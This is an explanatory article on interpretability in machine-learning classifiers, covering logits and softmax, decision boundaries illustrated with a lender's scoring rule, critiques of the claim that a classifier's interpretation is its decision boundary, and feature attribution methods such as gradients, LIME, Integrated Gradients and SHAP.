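# Decision boundaries, feature attributions and what counts as interpretability in classifiers

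## What a classifier computes and what the dispute is about

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters sort email into two classes, diagnostic tools select among candidate diseases, and a language model selects its next word-piece from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Most classifiers learn their rule from examples, and the rule can consist of millions of numbers that no person chose. Interpretability researchers try to make these rules understandable, but they disagree about what would count as success.

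The demand for explanations comes from concerns that accuracy does not measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traced it to incomplete problem statements. A bank may want a fair loan classifier, for instance, but have no full definition of fairness to train or test against, and an explanation can help reveal that gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw no need for explanations where engineers understand the problem well, as in sorting mail by postal code. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, points out that an applicant whom an automated system turns down for a loan wants to know why, whether the decision was fair and what would change it.

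### Scores, probabilities and labels

Many classifiers, including neural networks, compute a raw score called a logit for each class and choose the class with the highest logit as the label. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* uses the example of three classes, cat, chicken and dog. If an image gets the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for these classes, in that order, its label is "chicken".

Logits are not probabilities. These three sum to 3.5, and nothing prevents a logit from being negative. The softmax function converts them: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With n classes and logits z₁, …, zₙ, the probability of class i is

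pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

In the example the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The ranking stays the same, so anyone who wants only the label can skip this step.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Chicken leads cat by 1.2, and e^1.2 is about 3.3, so the model gives chicken about 3.3 times the probability of cat. With two classes there is only one difference, s, the first logit minus the second. The softmax then reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where p is the probability of the first class, and the label changes where s crosses zero.

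Doubling all the logits would not change any input's label, but it would raise the probability of chicken in the example from 0.69 to 0.90. The probabilities therefore include a degree of confidence that the labels lack. Checking whether that confidence is justified (whether images with a 69% score for chicken turn out to be chickens 69% of the time) requires fresh data.

### Regions and boundaries

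A decision region is the set of inputs that receive the same label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where these regions meet. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) gives a topological definition, under which a point is on the boundary if every ball around it, however small, contains inputs with different labels. Duda's course page *Decision Boundaries* describes the boundary as the points where two or more categories tie. The two descriptions usually pick out the same points, but categories can also tie at a point where the label is the same on both sides. For example, if one class has a logit of 0 everywhere and the other has a logit of −x², they tie at x = 0, but the first class has the higher logit on both sides.

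When each logit is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, the boundaries are flat (a line for two features, a plane for three, a hyperplane for more), and each region is a single convex piece. In a neural network with hidden layers, the boundaries can curve and a region can consist of several separate pieces. Labbaf and colleagues trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, to sort patients into high and low risk of heart attack from 13 features. The label depended partly on a relation between age and cholesterol, which separate limits on the two features could not capture.

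### A lender with two numbers

Consider a lender that scores applicants by the formula

s = 2·income − debt − 4,

with income and debt both in tens of thousands, and approves an application if s is above 0. The decision boundary is the line 2·income − debt = 4. On a chart with income across and debt upwards, the line runs through the points (2, 0) and (4, 4), and the lender approves everyone below and to the right of it. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 scores 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, and the lender refuses.

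There are four different things one might know about this refusal, and it is easy to run them together.

The label is the least of them. Countless other rules would refuse the same applicant, including a rule that refuses everybody.

The score, −2, also shows how far the applicant fell short. If the lender treats s as a difference between two logits, the classifier assigns approval a probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. But an applicant who sees only the score knows that two more points are needed, but not what earns points.

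Someone who knows the whole boundary and which side of it the lender approves can work that out. This applicant would reach the line with an income of 4 or with a debt of 2, and a higher income or a lower debt than that would bring approval. Someone who knows the boundary and the approved side can also work out the label of every other possible applicant. But the line does not determine the score. A lender using 4·income − 2·debt − 8 would have the same line and make the same decisions, but this applicant's score would be −4 and the probability of approval about 0.02.

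Programs can also differ in how they calculate the same score. One program might double the income, subtract the debt and subtract 4. Another might calculate income minus debt and income minus 4, then add the two results, which are −1 and −1 for the refused applicant. The two programs give the same score for every applicant, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding in applications and recording the scores. But only the second calculates income minus debt as a separate step, and a programmer who had to repair or modify the system would need to know which program was running.

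Anyone who has the program can in principle work out all the scores, then use the scores to find the line and the line to find each label. None of these steps can be reversed, because different lines can give the same label, different scores can give the same line, and different programs can give the same scores. With two features, a person can do the work on paper. A classifier of the same simple type that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories, another example in *Softmax Regression*, already has 7,840 weights. In a neural network, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which people have no chance of following, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. A person can therefore have the complete file for a classifier and understand very little of how it works.

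### Local or global, built in or added afterwards

Two distinctions organise most writing on the subject. The first is between local explanations, which concern a single decision, and global explanations, which concern the classifier as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of local interpretability is the reason a lender rejected a particular loan application. In the refusal above, "At your income, a debt below 2 would have been enough" is a local explanation, while the line itself is a global one.

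Writers use "global" in two senses. *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a 2025 draft specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses the word for explanations of how a model produces its predictions. Molnar uses it more loosely, for methods that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. The looser sense can mislead, because a statement such as "Applicants with more debt score lower on average" counts as global even though nobody could reconstruct the lender's decision boundary from it.

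The other distinction is between explanations built into a model and those added afterwards. In the first case, the designer restricts the model to a form that people can follow, such as a short decision tree or a formula with two weights. In the second, called post hoc, an analyst explains a finished model. The analyst might fit a surrogate model, a second and supposedly simpler model that imitates the first, or compute a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to one output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, divide the methods in their own field in the same way. The two distinctions are independent. Walking one applicant through the lender's formula is local and uses only what the designer built in, whereas a surrogate for the whole of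 a large network is global and post hoc.

Readability is a matter of degree. The ISO/IEC draft calls for the model to hold its criteria "in an intelligible way", and adds that millions of parameters do not usually qualify. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if for anything. Even the lender's formula takes some work to read. If s is a difference of logits, an extra 10,000 of income multiplies the odds of approval by e², about 7.4, but the reader has to calculate that figure from the weight after the fact.

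### Four answers

People disagree about what counts as an interpretation of the lender's classifier. Some say it is the decision boundary, here the line. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, present a theorem that the interpretation of a classifier is equivalent to its decision boundary. Others would give the refused applicant a feature attribution, two numbers for how much income and debt each contributed to the −2, because the applicant asked about one decision. A third group would call neither of these an interpretation until a person understands it. On Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a system is interpretable to the extent that its workings can be put to a person "in understandable terms". A fourth group says that interpreting the classifier means explaining the program it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals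 of AI models, distinguishes studying a model through its inputs and outputs from studying how it computes those outputs. The survey allows the word "interpretability" for both, but people who hold the strict form of the fourth view allow it only for the second. For them, the lender's two programs need different interpretations even though they produce identical scores.

There is no accepted definition of "interpretability" that could be used to choose among the four. Doshi-Velez and Kim found "little consensus" in 2017, and in October 2026 Zhong still found none on how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong reports that some authors think a model with a transparent mechanism explains its outputs by default, others think an explainable model is always interpretable but an interpretable one may fail to yield valid explanations, and many use the two words interchangeably. ISO/IEC's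 *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the published version of the draft, notes "terminological inconsistency" and adopts "explainability" as its umbrella term for whatever enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Gambhir and colleagues instead use "explainability" to mean connecting a model to what is already known about its subject. For the lender, that would mean relating the weight on debt to what economists know about default. They use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings, and they leave open whether these are good definitions.

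Practitioners seem to lean the same way in how they use the term. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output, which is close to the fourth answer. But fifteen interviews about language processing are evidence of how one community uses the term, and they cannot settle what a refused applicant or a regulator should want.

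The dispute is partly about words. Two people could agree on the lender's line, every applicant's score and every instruction in the program, and still disagree about whether the refused applicant has received an interpretation. No experiment could settle that disagreement. Lipton concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first define it. Once people do that, much of the dispute becomes questions that can be answered. Mathematics can show whether the two numbers attributed to income and debt determine where the line lies. An experiment can show whether a loan officer who sees those numbers predicts the next decision better than one who sees the line, and the result doesn't depend on which of the two is called an interpretation.

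## The view that the decision boundary is the interpretation

People who treat the boundary as the interpretation start from the fact that a classifier's job is to label inputs, so an account that gets every label right covers everything the classifier decides. For the lender who approves applicants when 2·income − debt is above 4, they would say that the line and which side of it means approval are all there is to interpret.

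### Why the boundary is attractive

A lender's decision boundary covers every applicant, including people who have not applied yet. "Your debt counted against you" may be true of one refusal but no help with the next application, whereas anyone who knows the boundary can determine both decisions. The boundary is also a fact about the lender's model, so two auditors who measure it correctly will get the same answer, regardless of what they know about lending or who pays them. Clarity depends more on the reader, because an explanation that is clear to a statistician may be opaque to an applicant.

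Decision boundaries also allow comparisons between classifiers with different internal structures. *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (Melnik, 2002) presents a method for extracting qualitative information from decision regions, which lets an analyst compare a neural network's classification strategy with that of a quite different type of model.

Much of what people want from an explanation also follows from the regions. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes each class by a logical formula that is true of exactly the inputs with that label, and calls these formulas "all we need to explain decisions". In one example, a decision tree answers yes or no from a person's age and body mass index (BMI). It answers yes if the BMI is at least 30 for people under 18, at least 27 for people from 18 up to 40, and at least 25 for people of 40 or over. A 42-year-old with a BMI of 28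 therefore gets a yes. Without looking at the tree, one can work out from the yes region that being at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27 would have guaranteed this answer, as would being at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. One can also work out changes that would have led to a no, for example a BMI below 25.

These results don't depend on the type of classifier. In another of Darwiche's examples, a classifier uses three test results to calculate the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if it is at least 0.90. A small decision graph containing no probabilities gives the same answer for all eight combinations of results, so the two get the same explanations. According to *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), researchers have also applied the approach to random forests and binary neural networks.

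But Darwiche does not offer the whole yes region as the reason for a decision. That would give everyone who got a yes the same reason, an answer Darwiche calls "trivial". Someone still has to work out which parts of the region are relevant to the 42-year-old. Explanations can therefore be derived from the labelled regions, which is a weaker claim than saying the regions are the explanation.

### The theorem, step by step

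Dong and colleagues make the stronger claim and offer a proof. They object that most explanation methods match a model only near one input, and they want explanations that match it over the whole input space. They call this global fidelity "completeness", a word with a different meaning in work on feature attribution.

Dong and colleagues also give a reason for looking only at a model's outward behaviour. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each. Dong and colleagues infer that it most likely has no intrinsic mechanism to find. They don't give enough support for this inference. The lender's two programs in the previous section compute the same linear function, yet only one has a step that calculates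 income minus debt.

The theorem rests on their idea that a model is explainable if we know the global effect of each parameter on the output. A derivative is not enough, they add, because it gives only the effect of a small change at one point. They count linear and piecewise linear models as explainable, and deep networks and ensembles (models that pool the outputs of many smaller ones) as black boxes. These categories overlap, because a deep network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Dong and colleagues call such a network a "lazy explainable model" because one can retrieve the linear formula for any particular input, but listing the formulas for all the regions would take far too long.

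They then define interpretation as approximation. An explainable model E is an interpretation of a model f, within an error δ, if

|f(x) − E(x)| < δ for every input x.

For classifiers, they require exact equality instead of closeness. If F is the function that gives the label, E is a classifier interpretation of F when E is explainable and E(x) = F(x) for every input x. They call either kind of interpretation CLIME, for "complete local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".

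Their printed definition of the boundary contains a slip. It puts a point on the boundary between classes i and j if every ball around the point, however small, contains inputs xᵢ and xⱼ with f(xᵢ) = f(xⱼ). That is true of every point in the input space, because nothing stops xᵢ and xⱼ from being the same input. The condition should be

F(xᵢ) = i and F(xⱼ) = j,

which is the definition that Labbaf and colleagues use, applied to one pair of classes. *Towards the Linear Algebra Based Taxonomy of XAI Explanations* (2023) has this condition for balls of one fixed radius, which gives a thin band around the boundary instead of the boundary itself.

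A proposition connects the two kinds of interpretation by stating that E gives the same labels as f if δ is small enough. This is true at any single input, because if class i leads every other class by a margin m, errors below m/2 cannot change the label. But the margin approaches zero near the boundary, so in general no single δ works for all inputs. Suppose someone interprets the lender's score s by s + 0.01. The two scores differ by only 0.01 everywhere, but an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2.005 has s = −0.005, so the lender refuses, while the interpretation gives 0.005, which means approval. A smaller constant would reduce the number of such applicants but not eliminate them.

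Identical labels also do not guarantee close scores. Doubling the lender's formula changes no labels, but the doubled score can be any distance from the original. The theorem requires only identical labels, so the gap in the proposition does not affect it.

Theorem 1 states that the classifier interpretation is equivalent to the decision boundary. The boundary divides the input space into decision regions, and listing these regions describes the interpretation E. Conversely, E and the classifier F give every input the same label, so their regions are the same and meet in the same places. The proof defines where two regions meet as their intersection, but this is empty because no input has two labels. This can be fixed by including each region's edge in the region before taking the intersection.

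### What the theorem leaves out

Labelling the regions requires more information than the boundary alone. Dong and colleagues define each region as the set of inputs to which F gives a certain label, so their labels come from F. A second lender who approved everyone with an income below 2 plus half their debt, and refused everyone above it, would have the same boundary as the first but make the opposite decision on every applicant not exactly on it. With three or more classes, knowing which pair of classes each stretch of boundary separates can sometimes reveal the labels. For example, a region that touches both a cat–dog boundary and a cat–chicken boundary must be cat. With two classes, this doesn't help, and someone has to supply the label of at least one input.

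That repair is simple, and most people who talk about "having the boundary" probably assume it. But the theorem is then about labelled regions, which are what Darwiche uses.

Confidence is harder to recover from the boundary. As the previous section showed, the lender's line does not determine any applicant's probability of approval. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, point out that a label in a two-class problem is one bit of information about an input, while the confidence score contains more. A defender of the boundary can fairly reply that this lender acts on the label alone, but a hospital that ranks patients by risk needs the scores. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' general definition of interpretation, which required the explainable model to match the original's output values. They dropped that requirement for classifiers without explaining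 why the scores no longer mattered.

The largest gap is that the definition of a classifier interpretation includes the term "explainable", but the proof never uses it. Every step would still hold if E were any function, however obscure. The proof shows only that two classifiers give the same label to every input exactly when they have the same labelled regions, which is true almost by definition and implies nothing about what makes a model explainable.

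An exact copy of a black-box classifier gives every input the same label as the original, so it has the same decision boundary. If having the boundary is enough to interpret a classifier, then copying the classifier's file interprets it. Anyone who says the copy is not an interpretation because nobody knows what its parameters do is requiring more than the boundary, and that further requirement needs its own defence.

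Engineers already make such copies without claiming to interpret anything. In *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) define copying as building a new model whose decisions match the original's across the whole input space. They generate artificial inputs, label them with the original model and train the copy on the results. This requires neither the original's parameters nor its training data. A copy may be fairer than the original or easier to update. It is also easier to interpret if the engineer chooses a readable type of model for it, but not merely because it matches the original's boundary.

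In practice, a readable copy may not match the original very well. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) tried the idea on mortgages from the bank BBVA. Their original model, a large collection of decision trees, predicted defaults with an accuracy of 0.79 on test data. Single decision trees that copied it, trained on a million artificial applications, averaged about 0.74, so they must have disagreed with the original on at least about 5% of the test loans on average. Neither accuracy is impressive, because borrowers had repaid 1,025 of the 1,328 loans, and predicting repayment for everybody would have scored about 0.77.

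None of this rules out an exact and readable interpretation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so the model would already have been interpretable. This doesn't follow if faithfulness only requires matching the model's labels. Darwiche's probability calculation and decision graph give the same answers, but a nurse could follow the graph more easily. Gambhir and colleagues place interpretability primarily in a model's form, not in its particular output values. On that view, the graph is more interpretable than the calculation even though their decision regions are identical, and an analyst who finds it has achieved something. It remains unclear which forms count as interpretable and whether anyone can produce one for a neural network.

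### Dong and colleagues' own candidates

Their most direct candidate is DecisionNet, which rewrites a piecewise linear network as a network with a single hidden layer. The original network's boundary consists of flat pieces. DecisionNet has one neuron for each piece, and the neuron's output shows which side of that piece, extended across the whole input space, an input lies on. Inputs with the same pattern of sides must have the same label, because no boundary runs between them. The analyst passes the training set through DecisionNet, records the label for each pattern, and then looks up labels by pattern. Every parameter has a geometric meaning because it tilts or shifts one flat surface.

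On a toy dataset with two features, DecisionNet needed 15 neurons to match the 100% accuracy of a network with 30 hidden neurons. Dong and colleagues then trained a network with 24 hidden neurons to tell T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset of small clothing images. DecisionNet matched its 99.80% accuracy with 5 neurons. Five surfaces allow at most 32 patterns, so the whole lookup table would fit on a page. Writing out the surfaces would take more than a page, because each has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels.

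DecisionNet is the best evidence in the paper that a boundary can have a simpler form than the network that produced it. It is not yet an exact interpretation, because Dong and colleagues still use the original black-box network to label any input that produces a pattern not found in the training set. They find the pieces of the boundary by querying samples, and if the samples miss a piece, inputs on both sides of it can share a familiar pattern. DecisionNet would then give those inputs the same label without falling back on the original network. Equal accuracy on a dataset cannot rule this out. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents a more recent method that also keeps the work manageable by building only the branches needed for observed data.

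Networks with curved activation functions need an extra step, in which Dong and colleagues replace each curve with straight segments. They start from the lines the curve approaches at its extremes and add a tangent where the error is largest. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with sigmoid units (an S-shaped curve) had an accuracy of 88.44%, and its five-segment version had 88.51%. They remark that the approximation is sometimes more accurate than the original. This is a defect in an interpretation, because the two networks must have disagreed on at least 7 of the 10,000 test images.

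For other kinds of model they propose distillation, which trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher was LeNet, a small convolutional network for images, and the student was a ReLU network with layers of 256 and 64 hidden neurons. The student gave the same label as the teacher to 92.82% of the Fashion-MNIST test images. On a random 2,000 of those images, the student matched the teacher 93.45% of the time, and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, matched it 9.75% of the time.

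The student's 92.82% agreement with LeNet is less impressive than it looks. LeNet labelled 89.16% of the test images correctly and the student 89.80%, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least about 79% of the images. A useful comparison would be an identical network trained on the true labels, without LeNet's outputs. Dong and colleagues trained one, which reached 89.02% accuracy, but they don't report how often it agreed with LeNet. It is therefore unclear how much of the student's agreement comes from learning about LeNet and how much from both networks learning to classify clothes.

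Their definition also requires identical labels on every input, but the student and teacher label 718 of the 10,000 test images differently. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the scheme preliminary and short of complete approximation. It is unclear whether the student is easier to understand than its teacher, since it has about 218,000 weights and biases and counts as explainable only because it is piecewise linear.

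A surrogate can agree with a model on test images and still use a feature that the model ignores. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate that used race could reproduce most of the predictions and mislead judges about how the model works. Changing only a defendant's race would not change the model's label, so it could not change the label of a surrogate that matched the model on every possible input. An exact boundary therefore has an advantage over a surrogate with 93% agreement on a sample.

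### Whether the comparison with LIME is fair

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, claimed only that its explanations would match the classifier near the input being explained. They thought an explanation often could not be completely faithful unless it was "the complete description of the model itself". A low score for global fidelity would therefore not be surprising, but Dong and colleagues had LIME explain each of the 2,000 images and then predict the label of that same image, a task on which a local method should do well.

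The score of 9.75% is low enough to suggest a problem with the test. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes with 7,000 images each (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017). Random guessing would agree with LeNet on about 200 of 2,000 images, and LIME agreed on 195. If LIME's explanations had held any usable information about which class LeNet predicted, the score should have been well above 10%.

A likely cause is the step from explanations to labels. LIME explains each class separately. An explanation of the "coat" score shows which parts of the picture raise or lower that score, so choosing among ten labels would require ten such explanations and a way of comparing them. Dong and colleagues do not describe how they did this. Their comparison is weak evidence against LIME, and it provides no evidence that the student is an interpretation. A fairer test would take one class at a time, alter each picture slightly,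 and measure how well LIME and the student each predict the change in LeNet's score.

### Taking people out of the definition

In *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021) deliberately drop the word "explainable". They regard explanations designed for human understanding as subject to human biases, and they want to give policymakers an unbiased number for comparing models.

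They take their basic idea from Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, who compares interpretation to a trainee radiologist questioning an expert. A known model A queries a black box B and adjusts itself to imitate B's answers. The interpretability of B by A is the share of the initial uncertainty about B's boundary that this process removes:

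I = (H_before − H_after) / H_before,

where H stands for uncertainty. A score of 1 means that no uncertainty remains. Agarwal and colleagues state that A need not be any easier for a person to understand than B.

To calculate H they count cells, which are regions where a model behaves in one uniform way. A model with C cells and c possible labels has roughly c^C ways of assigning labels to cells, and they use this number as the model's entropy. They set H_before to B's entropy and H_after to B's entropy minus A's, or to zero if A's is larger. The score then reduces to

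I = min(H_A / H_B, 1).

Suppose there are two labels and B has 4 cells, so H_B is 16. If A has 3 cells, H_A is 8 and the score is 0.5. If A has 4 or more cells, the score is 1.

A copy of the black box therefore scores 1, and so does any model with more cells than the black box. The score ignores where the cells are. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy ignores the shape of the boundary, but the consequences are serious. For example, a rule that can approve or refuse applicants only by their income has two cells, like the lender's formula, so it "interprets" the lender with a score of 1, although no income threshold can reproduce a sloping line. The count also doesn't support their statement that a score of 0.9 means A can match 90% of B's boundary, because with two labels the only possible scores are 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

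In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues use a different calculation, based on how the probabilities that A gives to B's labels change after A has trained on them. The printed formula makes the remaining uncertainty infinite whenever A and B agree, so the published scores presumably come from a corrected version. Even so, in one experiment the scores differed where accuracy did not. They trained a network on photographs of 40 human actions, such as holding an umbrella, and had a second network of the same design imitate it from cropped photographs. Accuracy was about 70% for all three ways of cropping, but the interpretability score was higher when the crop contained the relevant objects. They present this as a link between their measure and human understanding. That is an odd argument for the measure, because it is meant to work without relying on human understanding.

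In Mukhopadhyay's own experiment, a linear classifier imitated a convolutional network on images of 256 black or white pixels. It reached a perfect score of 1 by the second round of queries in all ten runs, but the test used only 4,068 of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Mukhopadhyay calls the resulting lower bound on confidence "flimsy".

### Putting "explainable" back

Other researchers restrict what can serve as an interpretation, usually by requiring it to be simple. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow the interpreter to be a machine, but it must belong to, and stay in, a simpler class of models, which excludes a copy of the black box. They then measure how much the information it receives reduces its errors on a task. An interpreter can do well on this measure without reproducing the black box's boundary at all.

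*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an approximation as a model that matches the black box closely enough on some set of inputs. An approximation counts as an explanation only if its complexity is also low. By that standard, Theorem 1 is about perfect approximation.

The requirements that an interpretation be exact and that people be able to follow it can conflict. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any significantly simpler function must differ from the original on some inputs. Dong and colleagues require an interpretation to give the same label as the classifier on every input, so the two are the same function and their shortest programs have the same length. An analyst can still remove unnecessary parts, as DecisionNet did in going from 24 neurons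 to 5. But if the shortest program for a classifier's labels is too long for anyone to follow, no interpretation of that classifier can be both exact and short. No general procedure can calculate this length, so the theorem does not identify which classifiers lack such an interpretation.

Short programs can be unreadable too. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds the requirement that a model apply its user's concepts as the user does. The user, who need not be human, has a fixed set of symbols and meanings. If the user thinks an object is round, the model must treat it as round. Someone who thinks about clothes in terms of sleeves and collars could examine all five of DecisionNet's surfaces, each a list of 784 pixel weights, and find neither concept.

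## The view that feature attributions explain a classifier's decisions

If the lender gave the line 2·income − debt = 4 as the reason for a refusal, every refused applicant would get the same reason, as with Darwiche's yes region. People who favour feature attributions want a reason that depends on the applicant.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues made an early version of this case in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). They objected that most classifiers labeled an input without indicating why, and that most methods of ranking features did so for a whole dataset at once, where opposite effects can cancel out. In one of their examples, a classifier separates the flower Iris versicolor from two other species. Petal size matters most, but Iris setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and Iris virginica has larger ones. Someone who wants to know why a particular flower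 is not a versicolor therefore needs to know whether its petals are too small or too large, not just that petal size matters.

Darwiche's logical formulas also yield reasons for single decisions, but only after someone has worked out the decision regions. Attributions are available even for classifiers whose regions nobody could write down. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they explained one of its decisions, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts presumably shared this quirk, so the accuracy figure did not reveal it. The classifier's boundary had the same fault, but nobody would have seen it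 there because the space has one dimension for every word.

### Slopes and nearby samples

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. For the lender's classifier, the gradient is (2, −1), because an extra 10,000 of income raises the score by 2 and an extra 10,000 of debt lowers it by 1. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the probability instead of the score. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, this gradient is about (0.21, −0.10).

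Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify photographs. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ its score is approximately

S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the gradient at I₀. They compute w in one backward pass through the network, take the absolute value for each pixel (the largest of the three, for a colour image) and display the results as a picture, called a saliency map. Bright pixels are those where the smallest change would affect the score most.

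In a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs, an entry that used feature attribution maps had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on examples with marked locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The first result is good for a network trained without marked locations, although a separate step that grouped pixels by colour helped to outline the objects. The competition tested whether the maps found the object, not whether the network relied on it.

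Gradients have two drawbacks as explanations of individual decisions. The lender's gradient is (2, −1) for every applicant, so it is no more specific to one applicant than the line is. A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network with a single feature, x. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would have been 0 if x were 0.

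LIME looks at a neighbourhood instead of a single point. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a post or patches of similar pixels. It then makes altered copies by removing random selections of these parts, and records the classifier's output f(z) for each altered copy z. Copies that are closer to the original get more weight, according to

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

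where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g that uses at most K parts, aiming to make the weighted error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible. Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are present. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail. If a classifier labels all sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal why. If the classifier's score is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well, though the analyst can measure and report the error. The analyst also has to choose σ, K and what "removing" a part means. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues turn the patch grey.

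### Measuring from a baseline

Integrated Gradients and SHAP make that last choice explicit by measuring contributions against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows the straight line from the baseline b to the input x and gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

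The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example where the score levels off, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

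Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the features as players. One starts with the expected score when no features are known, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected score. Since the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

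φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are 2ⁿ sets to consider for n features, so analysts usually estimate the sum from a sample. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted fit produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula, and one of their estimation methods uses this version of LIME.

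Both methods are easy to calculate for a linear model. Integrated Gradients reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), the weight times the feature's difference from its baseline, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula for SHAP, assuming the features are independent and using each feature's average as its baseline. They mistakenly state that the attributions start from the model's constant term, which is −4 for the lender, when they should start from the average applicant's score.

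### Completeness and linearity

Many formulas could divide a score among features, and usually no known right answer exists to check them against. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the input's score minus the baseline's score:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b).

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy", because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. SHAP satisfies it because the changes from adding features one at a time sum to the total in every order, so their averages do too. Completeness is appealing because it assigns every part of the change to some feature and counts no part twice.

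Sundararajan and colleagues say completeness is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as in estimating insurance premiums, "and not just to pick the top label". The lender uses the score only to pick the label, so it is not clear that a refused applicant needs the score divided exactly among the features.

Linearity requires that if one model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the lender's second program adds income minus debt to income minus 4. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, the refused applicant's attributions for income and debt are 3 and −4 from the first part and 3 and 0 from the second. They add up to 6 and −4, the same as for the single formula. With linearity, an analyst can explain a model that averages many smaller ones by explaining each separately.

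Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. Like people who equate interpretation with the boundary, they don't distinguish between the lender's two programs.

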